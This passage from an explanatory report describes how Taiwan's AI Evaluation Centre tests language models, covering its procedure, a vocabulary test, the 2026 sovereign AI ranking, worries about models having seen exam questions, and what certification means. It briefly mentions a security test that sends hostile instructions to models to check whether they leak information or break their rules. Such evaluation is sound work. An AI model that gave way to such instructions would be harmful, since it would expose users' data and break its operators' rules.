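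The trip report comes closest to an official answer. 林 and 鍾 write that involving developers, users and third-party testing bodies would help make evaluation objective. They describe BSI as free from government and shareholder influence, and see it as a useful reference for the centre's work with outside testers. Tang's earlier assurance about "an independent setup" dealt with a different conflict, the state's double role with TAIDE. ADI's case therefore depends on private laboratories, certification bodies and an accreditor that doesn't answer to it, and the ministry named none of these in its report for 2024.

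## How the centre tests a language model, and what it has published

### The 2024 procedure

Software ran almost all of the centre's first test. Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' draft guideline of March 2024, the developer connects the model to the testing tool through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The tool receives only the model's answers. In ADI's sample code, the tool sends an OpenAI model an English sentence with an instruction to translate it into traditional Chinese, then collects the reply.

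The developer also declares the model's settings, which ADI asks for so that the test matches the product. One of them, temperature, controls how random the choice of each word is, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Others limit the length of an answer or discourage repetition. ADI depends on the developer to declare the settings honestly, because a tester who has only the answers can't easily tell whether customers will get the same model.

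Once the tester has chosen the test items, risk level and field of use, the tool runs the questions, scores the answers and displays the results. ADI doesn't explain how the risk level or the field changes the questions, and it sets no pass mark.

The first version covered five of the ten criteria:

- Accuracy: the tool checks whether the model uses words typical of Taiwan, which it takes from a bank of nouns, verbs, adjectives and specialist terms.
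- Reliability: the model picks out the keywords in a short text, does the same for a text it wrote itself, and translates a sentence that contains a wrong character or two characters in the wrong order.
- Security: the tool sends the model hostile instructions and checks whether it gives away information or breaks its rules.
- Privacy: the tool asks questions about identity card, telephone and credit card numbers, and searches the answers for anything in the format of such a number.
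- Fairness: the tool changes one trait in a question, from a list of 16 that includes religion, occupation and breastfeeding, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but some of them measure the criterion only roughly. The privacy test checks for a format, so an invented phone number would presumably count as a leak, while a true sentence about a named person's illness would not, even though ADI's own definition of privacy mentions health. The fairness test is imprecise because some answers ought to change depending on who asks. A pregnant woman who asks which painkiller is safe needs a different answer from a man asking the same question. ADI allows for people to help mark both tests, which should catch some of these errors.

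### The potato example

Tang demonstrated the accuracy test to four foreign AI companies in April 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript, the tool prompts a model to translate "please give me some potato" into Taiwanese Mandarin. The model should answer 請給我一些馬鈴薯, using *malingshu* for potato rather than 土豆 (*tudou*), the everyday word in China.

In Taiwan 土豆 often means peanut, so a recipe or an allergy warning that uses it to mean potato could mislead someone. A model that uses 土豆 for potato has also probably learned most of its Chinese from mainland text, so it may follow other mainland conventions too.

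A correct answer is weaker evidence, because 馬鈴薯 is also the vegetable's formal name in China, and a model with no particular knowledge of Taiwan could easily use it. Taiwanese people sometimes say 洋芋 too, and neither Tang nor ADI explains whether the tool accepts synonyms. The test also covers only vocabulary, so a model could falsely write that the 馬鈴薯 is native to Taiwan and still pass.

Tang said the questions drew on Taiwan's official vocabulary and common terms, and that the centre would share a sample with developers and hold back the rest. Holding some back is sensible, because a developer who has all the questions can train a model to answer them without otherwise improving it.

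### The meeting of 17 April 2024

At this meeting, the ministry discussed deceptive content and also asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for their language models. The centre had already begun a pilot with TAIDE, the government's own model, and Tang wanted the companies to join it. In return, they would get continuous reports on whether each new version did better or worse on questions they might not find elsewhere.

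All four were positive, and Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement to submit models, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It is unclear whether either did. An OpenAI model came first in the centre's September 2026 ranking, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI submitted it, because anyone can pay to use OpenAI's models through an API. The centre also didn't need Meta's help to test the models that Meta lets anyone download. Tang told the companies that the centre could test such models without permission, although it preferred an agreement.

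An agreement would have mattered because Tang hoped to test models before their release, when developers can still fix faults before the public encounters them.

Tang also said the centre would test image classification in 2024 and object detection in 2025, followed by audio and video. The 2026 rankings still covered only language models.

### The sovereign AI evaluation

By 2026 the centre was best known for ranking how well models understand Taiwan. The ministry calls this ranking its sovereign AI evaluation. Lin, the digital minister, explains "sovereign AI" by saying that a model's servers are subject to the law of the country they are in, and that a model usually reflects the views and ideology of the country that trained it.

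The ministry gave its reasons in a press release of 2 September 2026, which 邱 reproduces in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*. Lin argues in the release that language models generally understand traditional Chinese poorly, know little about Taiwan and lack a Taiwanese point of view. Even a model that answers in traditional characters may apply another country's laws or political narrative. For instance, a user who asks about tenants' rights could get fluent advice that applies in Shanghai but not in Taiwan.

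The likely cause is the training text. Most of the Chinese text used to train models such as ChatGPT comes from web pages in China, according to *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026), the Taiwanese site TechNews's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. The worry predates the ranking. In October 2023 a Taiwanese research body withdrew a model for traditional Chinese after it produced controversial answers, and the Control Yuan opened an inquiry into the government's language-model policy. The Control Yuan concluded that sovereign AI mattered to the survival of the nation's culture and values, and criticised the ministry for doing too little about training data.

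There is also a commercial reason, since the ministry wants Taiwanese software firms to turn their work into products and help other countries build their own models. Lin has named AI evaluation as a possible export, as reported in 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026).

The evaluation has three parts. The language part uses questions from the past five years of the Chinese paper in Taiwan's university entrance exam. The society and culture part uses questions from the social studies paper over the same period.

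The last part covers "Taiwan values". *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (吳, 2026) reports that Lin's rule is to pick matters on which Taiwan's governing and opposition parties agree with each other but not with China. Lin's example was the relationship between the media and the government. In Taiwan the expected answer is that the media are a fourth estate that keeps watch on the government, whereas in China they pass on the government's message.

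### The results

The centre began this evaluation in March 2025, according to Hon Hai Research Institute, part of the electronics group Foxconn. An early round may have covered 42 models. That number comes from *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), a blog guide that may be unreliable. It dates the round to 2024 but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and it wrongly describes testing as mandatory for high-risk products. It ranks Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first on Taiwan values and, among small models, ranks TAIDE above Google's Gemma.

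The centre published more results on 6 May 2026. Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that APMIC, a Taiwanese company that sells language models to businesses, announced that its ACE-1 model was in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values. The centre had tested 163 models by 29 July and 188 by 2 September, from the United States, Europe, China, Taiwan and elsewhere.

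The top four in September were:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol
2. Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5
3. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro
4. a model from the Taiwanese company Yating

Lin was most pleased that Yating's model came fourth. It has 30 billion parameters, while Lin put each of the three models above it at more than a trillion. The smaller model uses less power and doesn't necessarily need a large computing centre. Models from APMIC and Hon Hai also made the top 20.

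The order changed again in November, when Hon Hai announced that its new FoxBrain v2.1, with 31 billion parameters, ranked second on the results so far. According to 三立新聞網's *鴻海研究院FoxBrain 台灣主權AI評測居全球第2*, a Central News Agency report, FoxBrain correctly answered 96.20 percent of the Chinese questions, 91.37 percent of those on civic knowledge and 98.00 percent of those on Taiwan values. The institute warned that the scores reflect this set of questions under these conditions, not the model's ability in every language, reasoning task or industry.

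Neither the ministry's September release nor Hon Hai's announcement explains how the centre combines three scores into one rank, which matters when the leaders are close. If each question counts once and the centre ran the test once, a score of exactly 98.00 percent is possible only when the number of questions is either a multiple of 50 or more than 400. With 50 questions, one answer would change a model's score by two percentage points, which could well move it several places in the ranking.

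### Have the models seen the exam?

Taiwan's exam authority publishes the entrance papers and their answers, and teachers and cram schools discuss them at length online. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so the training data for a model released in mid-2026 could include most of the five years' questions and their answers. The model might then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

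A model can absorb exam material without anyone cheating, and the effect varies between models, which is the bigger problem for a ranking. A small model whose developer concentrates on Taiwanese text may have absorbed more of the material than a large general one. That could partly explain why models of about 30 billion parameters do so well against much larger ones. Another explanation is that their developers really have taught them about Taiwan, as the ministry hoped. It isn't possible to separate the two explanations using the published results.

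The centre could compare each model's score on the newest exam paper with its scores on older ones. A sharp drop on a paper that students sat after the model's training had ended would suggest that the model had memorised answers to the older papers. The January 2027 exam will be new to every model in the 2026 rankings. The ministry does not appear to have published scores by exam year.

The ministry adds to the difficulty because it both supplies developers with training text and ranks the models they build from it. Since December 2025 it has run a collection of Taiwanese text for training AI, which had grown to 6.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a year later, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). APMIC spoke at the ministry's anniversary event about training its models on local text. There is no sign that the collection contains test questions, and more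 than half of it comes from the environment ministry, on subjects such as water quality and climate. But if the centre later writes new questions from other ministries' documents, it will need to keep those documents out of the collection or accept that some models have already been trained on them.

The ministry wants other ministries to supply the laws, rules and professional knowledge of their fields as a basis for evaluation. Officials from the justice and education ministries and the financial regulator attended the September event, and Taiwan News reported that the centre would evaluate specialised models for industry. Such tests would be considerably more useful to a bank or a law firm than a high-school exam.

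### Whose values?

A government that tests models for "Taiwan values" could easily end up testing them for the governing party's values. Lin's rule for choosing values protects against this by requiring the opposition to agree. It also keeps the centre out of the arguments that divide Taiwanese voters.

But someone still has to decide what the parties agree on. The ministry's release says only that there is a degree of consensus in Taiwanese society, and doesn't explain who judged this or how. Parties may also agree on something that the public disputes, and a party may accept a principle but dispute most of its applications. Publishing a sample of the questions, with the evidence of consensus for each, would let outsiders check that judgement.

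The comparison with China narrows the test further. It leaves out values that people in Taiwan and China share, such as duty to one's parents, however important they are in Taiwan. The remaining values are probably mostly the principles of liberal democracy. An American or a German would also say that the press should watch the government, so a model can do well on the test without knowing much about Taiwan. This may be why American models rank so high.

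It is also unclear whether the questions test what a model knows or how it behaves. A model may correctly identify the Taiwanese view of the press when a question asks for it, then give a mainland account when a user asks about something else. The potato test is better in this respect because the model gets no hint that its word choice is being tested.

The September ranking is also awkward for the ministry's argument that foreign models lack a Taiwanese point of view, because three foreign models were among the top four. Lin could answer that these were the best of 188 and that many others did worse. That may be true, but the top four places can't show it. The ranking also covers only half of Lin's definition of sovereignty, since it measures a model's answers but not where its servers are. An American model on American servers can therefore win an evaluation of Taiwanese sovereign AI. A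 government office that cares about who can access its data would need to check the server location separately.

### What a "pass" means

In October 2025 APMIC announced that its model ACE-1-24B had passed the centre's trustworthiness test, and called it one of the first traditional Chinese models to do so. mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* carried the announcement, which does not include a score, a pass mark or a list of the tests the model took. It mentions security, fairness and explainability as indicators in the centre's framework, but the 2024 version of the tool had no test for explainability, though the centre may have added one since.

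The announcement also doesn't clearly distinguish a laboratory's report from a certification decision. According to the blog guide, developers can take a free practice test with about 1,725 public questions, then a formal test with confidential ones. ITRI's measurement centre is the first approved laboratory, and NICS reviews its report and issues the certificate. If the guide is right, one of the centre's two contractors tests models and the other certifies them, and APMIC's "pass" probably means that NICS accepted ITRI's results. A buyer would still need to know what standard the model had met.

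A pass also applies to one version of a model with one set of settings. Tang allowed for this by planning repeated reports, since a developer can change a model every few weeks. A bank that buys an ACE-1 model in 2027 should ask which version the laboratory tested.

The trust test and the sovereign AI ranking are separate, although both carry the centre's name. ACE-1's first place on Taiwan values in May does not show whether it leaks personal data, and a model could pass the trust test and rank poorly on the entrance exam. Lin said in July that the evaluations help users understand the risks of different models as well as their abilities. But the ministry does not appear to have published model-by-model results on the original trust criteria, so users mostly have to rely on what a company chooses to announce about those risks.
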